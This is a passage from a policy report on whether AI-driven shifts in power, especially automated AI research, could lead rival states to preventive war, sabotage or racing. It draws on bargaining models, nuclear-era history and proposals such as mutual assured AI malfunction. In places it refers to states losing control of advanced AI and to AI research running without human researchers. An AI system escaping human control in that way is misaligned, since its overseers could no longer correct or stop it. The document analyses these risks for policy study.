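Such a limit should not reassure the rival much. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, like the one in the earlier illustration, would be dangerous even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

### From better models to weapons and wealth

Automated research could speed up AI development without making AI much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might improve faster at the narrow tasks because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm takes less time to run, while a shortage of data slows progress elsewhere. Ord observes that recent progress has relied on training with answers a machine can verify, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Much of what decides wars, such as keeping an army supplied under fire or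 predicting how an enemy will react, can't be checked quickly.

The economic evidence so far shows little effect from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of whom thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks. Both forecasts could be right, since they describe different stages of AI development.

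New weapons also have to be manufactured and adopted by armed forces. In his Perry World House paper, Fearon imagines an AI that has brilliant ideas for coordinating drone swarms. Somebody would still have to build the plants and settle many small design choices, and the armed forces would have to learn to fight with the drones. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to rebuild its arms industry, and that doing so depends more on politics and organisation than on AI.

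Forecasts of the delay differ even within that collection. Karl Mueller, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, expects no artificial general intelligence before the 2030s, and he expects economies and militaries to take more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If Mueller is right, the leader's odds might take about six or seven years to shift, which is the threshold between war and peace in the example. If Brundage is right, the research could be far along while factories were still catching up, and the rival would see the leader's rise coming years in advance.

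Cyberattacks could shorten the path from AI research to military power because they need no factories. Fearon accepts that a state could gain greatly on the battlefield, at least for a while, if it alone could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable the enemy's communications and surveillance. He does not know whether that is realistic. If both sides had such tools, he expects a mildly calming effect, because neither could trust its own systems enough to start a complicated operation.

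### Why nuclear weapons might keep the shift small

Fearon's main argument is that no AI is likely to let one state safely invade another that has a well-protected nuclear force. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's people, so a state's safety depended on the size of armies and economies. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which favours the stronger side, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting more risk of nuclear use, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more.

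To escape this condition, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped nearly all of them. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned the first time. Air traffic operators can learn from faults in a complex system because it runs every day, but nobody can collect such data on a nuclear first strike. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

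The defender can also deliberately make the attacker's task harder. Decoys multiply the number of targets. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, an AI has no basis for predicting it until the order goes out. To guard against cyberattack, a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and protect its messages with printed tables of random codes. Even if an attacker disabled the command system, the effect would probably be temporary, and the attacker would still have to follow up with missiles or overthrow the government.

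Missile defence faces similar problems, since hypersonic missiles can change course at random and cheap decoys can overwhelm the sensors. States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small devices into its enemy's cities beforehand, as traffickers do with drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

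If Fearon is right, Δ is small in any war that threatens a nuclear state's survival, and d, the share that war destroys, is very large. Either would leave room for a peaceful deal. This protection against war is weaker when the stakes are less vital. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state take territory that its opponent values less, and he mentions an attack on American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. Even in that case, he guesses that AI will help defenders more, because an attacker has to cross open ground.

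### Why the shift might still be large

Others think AI could undo nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues include in this group Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. The fear is that AI could let a state find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile shield that nothing gets through. Fearon considers both unworkable. Mueller also lists claims from the wider debate that AI could bring explosive economic growth and let a state manipulate an adversary's politics. Some analysts judge, without any measurement to support the figure, that a state that alone reached superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

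The two camps disagree partly about how to reason about an intelligence no one has encountered. Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define an intelligence beyond human conception, and prefers to ask what it could not do. He argues that if analysts may assume AI can do anything physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such research everywhere, since nobody would be safe even from their own government. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their reply is a good reason to doubt anyone's confidence, including Fearon's, but it does not provide an estimate of Δ.

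Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. The countermeasures he describes depend on the defender having time to use them, and he notes that lags could matter when a state has to protect its conventional missiles. A government can put out decoys or disperse its launchers fairly quickly, but designing a new torpedo or rebuilding a command network takes years. If the leading state gained a decade of research in one year, a rival without similar AI would still have to develop its countermeasures at the old speed. The rival would regain some of that time because the leading state's factories would limit how fast it could produce what it had designed.

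A disarming capability would also reduce the leader's losses in a war, as well as improve its odds of winning. The earlier result, that a sufficiently destructive war always leaves room for a deal, assumed that war would be as destructive after the shift as before it. Suppose instead that war today would destroy 60% of the stake, but that AI would let the leader fight next year while losing only 5% of it. The leader could then take 17.1 by force (0.9 × 0.95 × 20), so the rival's best peaceful deal is worth only about 3.8. Fighting now is worth 4.8 (0.6 × 0.4 × 20), so the rival attacks. Under these assumptions, a deal would be possible only if war today destroyed at least about 69% of the stake. A leader that made nuclear war survivable for itself would therefore remove much of what had kept the rival from attacking early.

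### What the rival believes about the shift

In the Perry World House collection, Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AI actually advances than on what leaders believe about it, which makes the technical dispute less decisive than it appears. In the one-year version of the example, a rival that expects the leading state's chance to rise to 0.65 can accept a deal, while one that expects 0.9 attacks. Rivals could form these different expectations about the same laboratory, and both could be wrong.

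The available measurements will not show rival states how far or how fast automated AI research would shift power. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion unless one assumes the shape of the growth curve. If a laboratory's monthly progress rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, for example, an alarmed observer might conclude that growth was heading for infinity, but the same figures also fit a curve that never gets there. Patell and Guest think it more realistic that adversaries would be uncertain about a decisive advantage than sure of one, and that uncertainty could hold some of them back.

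Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that a long and ambiguous approach to artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than its arrival. She prefers a faster and more open race that gives governments a common picture of what to expect. Openness might correct a rival's overestimate of the leader. But the commitment problem can arise without any misunderstanding, and it would be at its worst if both governments agreed that the jump would be large and close. A faster race would also leave the leader fewer years to compensate the rival for waiting.

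The leading state may also privately expect a smaller Δ than its rival does, for example because its engineers report failed experiments and chip shortages. It would see little reason to offer compensation for a jump that the rival expects within two years. The rival could then attack to prevent a rise in power that would not have happened.

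## Whether a rival would strike, sabotage or race

In the formal model, a rival can choose only peace or all-out war, but real governments have more choices. A rival could strike a few targets, secretly sabotage the leader's work, speed up its own research, steal the leader's technology, or wait. All of these are less destructive than a war between great powers, but their effects may not last.

### The rival's choices

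The table gives rough judgments for two states that both have nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do.

| Choice | Cost to the rival | How long the effect lasts | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full war | Ruinous | For good, if one side wins outright | Extreme |
| Limited strike | High, since it is an open act of war | Until the leader rebuilds | High |
| Covert sabotage | Low | Until the leader finds and repairs the damage | Moderate, and higher if the leader identifies the attacker |
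| Faster racing | Money, and less care over safety | As long as the effort continues | Low at first, but it alarms the leader |
| Theft | Low | Until the stolen technology is out of date | Low |
| Waiting | Nothing now | Not applicable | None now, but the rival is weaker in any later crisis |

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay responds to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence through sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably not be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

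Sabotage is cheaper than an open strike and easier to deny. The Perry World House collection notes that a large conventional strike would be obvious, whereas a cyberattack or an assassination might stay secret. Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might then enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems. Both sides could expect to win, which would add Fearon's problem of private information to the commitment problem.

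Theft addresses the cause of the rival's fear, because a rival with the same technology can expect to fall less far behind. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) judges that American security is probably too weak to keep China from following technical developments inside American projects. But a stolen model doesn't come with the chips needed to run it on a large scale, and it becomes outdated quickly if the leader's research has begun to accelerate. If research moved ten times as fast, as in the earlier illustration, a six-month-old copy would be as outdated as a five-year-old one at the old pace, so the rival would have to keep stealing.

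A rival that waits may learn it had nothing to fear. IAPS notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. A government that shares those doubts has little reason to risk acting. If the doubts are wrong, it will have missed the years when acting was easiest.

### What a delay is worth

A war in Powell's model is worth 9.6 in total to the rival over all future years, where one year's full stake counts as 1. A strike that only postpones the leader's rise is worth less, because it gives the rival only a few more years on today's terms. If the two states always split the bargaining surplus evenly, the rival receives 0.58 of the stake each year until the leader's odds jump and 0.18 each year afterwards. With the jump due next year, peace is worth 0.58 + 19 × 0.18 = 4.00 to the rival. Each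 year of delay adds 0.40, discounted to the present.

Suppose also that a strike always works and lowers the rival's payoff by 0.2, and that the rival is left with nothing if the strike escalates into a major war. The last column of the next table gives the highest chance of escalation at which striking is still better for the rival than doing nothing.

| Delay the strike achieves | Gain from the delay | Rival's value if nothing escalates | Highest acceptable chance of escalation |
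|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.38 | 4.18 | 4% |
| 3 years | 1.08 | 4.88 | 18% |
| 5 years | 1.72 | 5.52 | 28% |
| 10 years | 3.05 | 6.85 | 42% |
| Permanent | 7.60 | 11.40 | 65% |

A strike that delays the leader by one year is hardly worth any risk, because the rival would soon face the same decision again. Repeated strikes would not help much. If each carried a 4% chance of escalation, ten would carry a chance of about a third. The leader would also learn from each strike to hide its work, spread it out or hit back.

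A three-year delay is worth 1.08 to the rival when the jump is a year away, but only 0.68 when it is ten years away, because the benefit comes so much later. The ten-year figure falls to 0.34 if there is an even chance that the jump will never come. A rival therefore has good reason to hold off while the leader's success looks distant or doubtful, and more reason to strike as that success gets closer.

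The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe have modelled this situation for nuclear weapons. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state can invest in a bomb while the other, with only imperfect information about its efforts and progress, decides whether to bargain or attack. The attacker can strike too early, too late, or at a programme that would have failed anyway. Their earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), finds that when one state already has a new weapon, war to stop another from getting it is more likely if the resulting shift in power would be large, probable and durable. For AI, durability seems to me the least settled of the three, since theft or imitation might erase a leader's advantage within months.

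A delay is worth more to a rival that can use the time to catch up. If a strike delays the leader by three years and the rival can automate its own research in that time, the jump it feared may never open a gap, and the strike is worth nearly as much as in the permanent case in the table. Sabotage and racing therefore support each other. A rival that trails by a few months might gain nearly everything from a delay, while one far behind gains little, so the close competitor may be the more dangerous one.

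### What happened when rivals were about to get the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because governments could foresee a large gain in a rival's power and discuss whether to prevent it. The United States faced that choice with the Soviet Union after 1945 and with China in 1963 and 1964, and Israel faced it with Iraq.

Between 1945 and August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. It knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one, and some Americans, including senior military officers, wanted to fight before it succeeded. No president agreed. The monopoly was weaker than it sounds, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper for President Truman, judged that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet government to surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that Americans would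 find a surprise attack morally repugnant. When Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly suggested in 1950 that the United States might start a war to secure peace, the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended a general, Orvil Anderson, for similar remarks. Eisenhower formally rejected preventive war in his 1954 security policy, despite the worries in his 1953 letter to Dulles.

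In the model's terms, the expected shift in power was large, but the United States could not win quickly and a war would have destroyed a great deal. American intelligence analysts also misjudged the timing. Weeks after the first Soviet test, they did not yet know of it and still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A government that had relied on their estimate to attack at the last safe moment would have been about four years late.

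China was much weaker, which makes American restraint more surprising. In July 1963 President Kennedy, alarmed by China's nuclear programme, had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to stop it, including American military action. Khrushchev was not interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson tell the story in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers said they would rather see China test a bomb than attack its installations without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

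The officials who looked most closely in 1964 thought the expected shift, Δ, was small. Their judgment holds up reasonably well, since a few Chinese bombs did not let China dictate terms to the United States. The case is therefore a poor test of what a government would do if it expected a shift as large as in the running example. But it suggests that officials asked to justify an attack will look hard at whether the threat is as big as people fear.

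On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft, escorted by six more, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had begun operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The United Nations Security Council condemned it. Iraq, which was at war with Iran and had no nuclear weapon, did not retaliate with anything close to the harm Israel feared from an Iraqi bomb. Israel had one main target, a low risk of escalation and an opponent that could not hit back hard.

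It is less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War exposed that programme. If so, the raid destroyed a reactor but strengthened Iraq's motive to build a bomb, and even an easy, successful strike can leave the attacker facing a more determined opponent whose programme it can no longer see clearly.

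Three cases cannot establish a rate. Larger samples are also hard to use, because the theory concerns the power shifts governments expect, while historical data record the shifts that took place, and a preventive war may stop an expected shift from happening. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson try to estimate expected shifts and find that larger ones are associated with a higher chance of war. This supports the theory in general but is much weaker evidence about two nuclear powers, because very few pairs of states in any historical sample have both had nuclear weapons.

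### How likely an attack over AI would be

The most direct assessment of an attack over AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by RAND, the American policy research organisation. It sets out the variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, ask how leaders would react, and work through three scenarios in which the pressure could lead to war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

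The risk of war depends mainly on the shift in power that leaders expect, and it is greatest when they expect a large shift soon. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, sums up the RAND work in his newsletter *Import AI 430*. He answers the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders plainly how much AI might change seems the obvious course but may also create the belief that makes an attack tempting.

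For AI, the size and speed of the expected jump remain in dispute, so a government that attacked today would risk war on the basis of a forecast. The jump might also be short-lived, unless research accelerates too fast for anyone to catch up. An attack would be dangerous and difficult, because both leading states have nuclear weapons and AI industries spread over many sites.

Uncertainty and the losses an attacker would expect weigh heavily against an attack today, which makes Burdette and Demelash's low estimate persuasive. Both could change, and a confirmed intelligence explosion, which Rendall and colleagues single out as the dangerous case, would remove much of the uncertainty.

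Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A possible reason, based on the model, is that a state that alone has AGI expects to lose ground as others catch up. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.9 today and will fall back to 0.4 in a year. Fighting now is worth 14.4 to it, and its best peaceful deal is worth 10.88. The gap of 3.52 is close to the 3.28 that led the rival to attack in the original example. But AGI may also let the state fight with much smaller losses. If its new weapons cut the losses from war to 5%, while a war after the others caught up would still destroy 20%, fighting now is worth 17.1 and the gap grows to 6.22. The state would also be acting on power it already has, so it would not need to trust a forecast.

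A rival that already fears a worse bargain has even stronger reasons to act early if it believes that the first state to reach AGI will attack to stop it from following.

A war over AI might also begin with a crisis over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues note that the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and that the United States and China already dispute its status. They think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to lead to war, and that fear of a disarming first strike, even if mistaken, could make governments quick to shoot. This seems more plausible than a sudden attack on a laboratory, since a government could act on its worries about AI within a conflict that its public and generals already understand.

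### Why rivals race

A rival close enough to catch up would most naturally race. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two states end up racing although both would prefer to go slowly. Each state chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. The state that develops AGI first gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller one, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added danger of losing control of AI, of new weapons in the wrong hands, or of war.

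A state that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). It benefits from accelerating only if that gain is larger than c. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Added danger from accelerating (c) | Both at baseline | One accelerates: it gets / the other gets | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 each | 6.6 / 3.4 | 5 each |
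| 3 | 6 each | 4.6 / 1.4 | 3 each |

When c is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both finish with 5 when they could have had 6. When c is 3, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it does better to accelerate too, because the danger is then already present and holding back only lowers its chance of winning. In this case, each state mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back.

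In a longer version of the model, the states choose again in every round, AGI may arrive in any round, and both get smaller benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues show that the states can keep each other at the baseline pace by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, as long as they expect enough rounds for the threat to matter. For example, c could stay at 1, and the ordinary benefits could be worth 1 a round to each state if both go slowly, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 to a state that accelerates alone. By my arithmetic from their formula, restraint would then hold until the chance that AGI arrives in the coming round passes about 60%.

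This is a problem for any agreement about AI, because the threat of punishment that sustains it fades as AGI nears. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches the same conclusion using a model in which states can cheat in secret. In that model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that would cheat only to reach AGI first is deterred only if others are likely to detect it. Once AGI seems imminent, too little time remains to punish cheating.

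In the 2025 report, both states are equally placed and agree on every figure, and neither can attack. A state that trails badly may gain little from racing. If accelerating raised its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, it would gain 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which would do little to ease its fear of the leader. Such a state is more likely to consider a strike or sabotage.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds hostile acts to the game. In his first version, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. The competition gets worse when he adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes a possible outcome only when he adds risks that build up for both sides, such as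 misuse or the loss of control over AI.

Repeated rounds worsen matters in one model and can sustain restraint in the other, which shows how much the results depend on the payoffs the modelers choose. No one has measured those payoffs. The models are more useful for identifying the conditions under which restraint would hold, and a danger shared by the two states is important in both.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the belief that best justifies racing also implies that racing could start a war. A government that races because it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage must expect its rival to think the same, and a rival that puts its survival first would then see losing the race as a mortal threat. A supporter of racing could reply that the rival will race anyway, so holding back removes neither the danger of war nor the danger of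 losing. This reply is strongest when the rival is in fact racing, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

### What players do in war games

War games cannot show how often real leaders would attack, because players risk nothing and the designers decide which moves are available. They can show which arguments seem compelling to people who have to choose quickly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND designed to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI progress, how beliefs about the speed of AI affect players' tolerance for risk, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND presents the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, so they can suggest ideas to test but can't support a numerical estimate of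 how likely an attack is.

Other games suggest that beliefs about a winner's advantage affect how aggressively players act. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game on the AI race in which teams typically play four governments and companies. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the front-runner from deploying AI that would transform the world, and the game's developers say this concern has been growing. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advise a simulated American national security adviser during a crisis over advanced AI. Participants who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response.

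These results fit the theory, though the premise of the games may partly produce them. Players in a scenario about a race to transformative AI are told that the shift in power is real, whereas a real government would doubt it.

### Protect, threaten, reassure

In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller groups ways to avert an attack on AI development into three approaches. A state can protect its AI programme so that an attack seems unlikely to work, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure the other side so that peace looks better than attacking. Each approach changes a different part of the rival's calculation, and the earlier example of a strike that delays the leader by three years shows the size of each change.

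Protection includes hardening sites, hiding them and being able to recover quickly. If the leader can recover in one year instead of three, the highest chance of escalation the rival would accept falls from 18% to 4%. Protection doesn't depend on trust, and it works against attackers whom nobody can identify. But hidden sites make it harder for a rival to check that the leader is keeping its promises, and a leader safe from attack has less reason to bargain.

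The threatened punishment has to outweigh the rival's net gain of 0.88 from the strike. If the leader could identify the attacker only half the time, the punishment would have to be twice as large, about 1.77. A threat that severe may not be credible as a response to a small act of sabotage. Mueller's approach of threatening punishment therefore suits open strikes better than the deniable attacks that a rival is more likely to choose.

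Reassurance, such as openness about AI programmes or technology sharing, raises the value of peace to the rival. Suppose the leader promised the rival an extra 0.05 of the stake in every year after the jump. Peace would then be worth 4.95 to the rival instead of 4.00, and the highest acceptable chance of escalation would fall to about 13%. But the leader would have to keep this promise when it is stronger, so the commitment problem applies in full. Technology shared now is worth more to the rival than a larger promise for later, because the leader cannot take back knowledge it has shared.

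In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The name comes from nuclear strategy. Mueller explains in RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) that the superpowers of the 1950s feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s each had forces that could survive one, and crises became less intense because neither had to act at once.

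The comparison works for the fear of sudden attack but less well for the commitment problem, since a rival that could survive a first strike might still expect to grow weaker. Resilience helps most if the rival has it too and expects to keep it as the leader grows stronger. A leader trying to avoid an attack might therefore do well to let its rival protect itself, even though that would give up some of the advantage from its research.

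## Threats meant to stop the leader, and programmes the rival cannot see

So far this report has treated the leader's rise as given and considered only how the rival reacts. But a government can choose to fund, permit, slow or forbid automated AI research, and it can expect other states to respond. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model that choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They conclude that a large shift in power should not cause a war if the rival can see it coming in time, because a leader that expects an attack will not start the build-up.

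Kocher summarises their starting point as the claim that shifts in power fast enough to threaten peace almost always follow from a state's decision to build new military power, and rarely from uneven economic growth. In the 1980s the German and Japanese economies grew quickly compared with the American one, but neither country chose to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered their growth a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a decision to build a bomb would have transformed relations between the two.

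### A game in which the leader chooses

The game runs in this order:

1. The leader decides whether to begin a build-up. It pays the cost now, but the new strength arrives only later.
2. The rival may or may not find out.
3. While the old odds still hold, the rival either attacks or offers the leader a share of the current benefit. The leader accepts the offer or fights.
4. If nobody fights, any new strength arrives and the two sides bargain again at the new odds.

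The rival has a chance to act after the leader pays for new strength but before the leader has it. In the running example, suppose that the rival makes the offers, as in Powell's version, and that the leader spends 3 on the build-up, on the scale where the whole stake is worth 20.

| What happens | Leader gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| No build-up, no attack | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Build-up, no attack | 11.0 | 6.0 |
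| Build-up, rival attacks | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| No build-up, rival attacks anyway | 6.4 | 9.6 |

If the rival can see the build-up, it will attack, because attacking gives it 9.6, more than the 6.0 it would get otherwise and more than the 6.32 the leader could offer at most. The leader knows this, so it holds back, which gives it 6.4 instead of the 3.4 it would get by building. The rival then has no reason to attack, and the commitment problem never arises.

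This works only if the rival would carry out its threat. In the example, the rival will tolerate a build-up that leaves the leader's chance of winning below about 0.68, so the leader can safely ignore any warning against it. Threats of this kind can therefore prevent the largest shifts, but smaller ones still happen peacefully and leave the rival worse off.

A hidden build-up changes the outcome. If it escapes notice, the leader gains 7.6 before subtracting the 3 it takes to build, so building is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping notice is above 39%. The rival can work this out too, and even without evidence it does better to attack once it puts the chance of a secret build-up above about 53%. If the leader always built, the rival would always attack. If the leader never built, the rival would have no reason to attack, and the leader would again gain by building. The only stable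 outcome is therefore one in which neither side's choice is predictable.

| Chance that the rival detects a build-up | Chance that the leader builds | Chance of attack without evidence | Total chance of war | Chance of war against a leader building nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 69% | 21% | 48% | 7% |
| 25% | 60% | 47% | 55% | 19% |
| 0% | 53% | 61% | 61% | 29% |

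These figures come from a simplified version of the game in which the rival may miss real evidence but never sees false evidence. They show how a state can attack a country that is building nothing, even when both governments reason correctly. A denial does not help the innocent country. As Kocher notes, Iran has always insisted that its nuclear programme is peaceful, which it would say whether or not that were true.

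The rival can deter the leader without being certain to detect a build-up. In the example, a 61% chance of detection is enough. A cheaper build-up is harder to deter, so if it cost 1 instead of 3, the rival would need an 87% chance.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq as their main example. They argue that the United States attacked a state with no nuclear programme because it could not be sure whether Saddam Hussein had one.

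Commenters on Kocher's essay disputed this. One quotes the political scientist David Lake, who questions whether there was any uncertainty, since nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Another cites press reports that the CIA had told the president in 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, which would make the uncertainty a pretext. The reply to the second point is that officials might have suspected the informant of being a double agent, or found other evidence more convincing.

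Lake's point is more damaging. In the model, the rival attacks because it cannot rule out a build-up, and its estimate of the danger is right on average. The model leaves out governments that are certain and wrong, and more evidence may not correct their error, because officials can explain away whatever does not fit. The Iraq war therefore supports the claim that a preventive war can hit a state that is not building up, but it gives weaker support to the claim that rational uncertainty caused the war.

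Kocher found the theory reassuring when he applied it to China. China had already acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, so that danger had passed. The main remaining danger he saw was a navy with global reach, which would take decades to build and be easy for the United States to monitor. AI research may progress faster and be harder to monitor.

### What a rival can see of AI research

| Part of AI development | What a rival can observe | What remains uncertain |
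|---|---|---|
| Chips | Output of a few manufacturers, and large purchases | Who controls chips in a third country |
| Data centres | Construction, size and heat | What the computers are doing |
| Electricity | Large and sudden demand | Whether it powers research or customer services |
| Released models | Test results and published evaluations | How much better the unreleased models are |
| Algorithms | Published papers and stolen documents | The size of unpublished gains |
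| Share of research done by AI | Whatever a company chooses to announce | The true figure |

The hardware is fairly easy to track. In the Perry World House collection, Brundage notes that a few companies, including NVIDIA in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, dominate the supply of advanced AI chips, and that large computing clusters need conspicuous amounts of money and energy. Governments and companies can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. But he doubts that outside signals alone can reveal whether a data centre's work is civilian or military, or whether it is authorised. Better algorithms also let a laboratory get more out of the same chips, and an observer counting chips would miss the gain.

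Building data centres is the slow, expensive step towards self-accelerating AI. Everyone can see it, but it reveals little about intentions, because companies build data centres to serve customers. Moving existing chips from customers to a large population of automated researchers could be quick and cheap, and it might leave no sign that a satellite could detect. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the investment that a rival needs to detect may be the one with the shortest delay and the lowest cost.

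Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, so a check thorough enough to tell them apart would expose economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. That could help with weapons but would do less to expose automated research, which uses the same systems for commercial and military ends.

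### A threat in place of a promise

If a rival cannot trust the leader's promise of restraint, it can instead try to make the build-up too dangerous to attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose such a policy for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

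*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens the others whether it succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of the system, it can dominate them. If it loses control, everyone may die. The paper therefore expects other states to disable such a project before it finishes, and a government that expects this has little reason to begin. This form of deterrence, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), does not require rivals to trust the leader's promises. The paper rejects a voluntary pause because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and because states would break an unenforced treaty.

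Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation. No defence can yet protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They still think states must work to keep the situation stable, and recommend that states tell each other which actions would bring which responses, from espionage to cyberattacks to missile strikes. States should also put data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Finally, states should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that ordinary AI services are left alone.

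*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. Its example is a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times.

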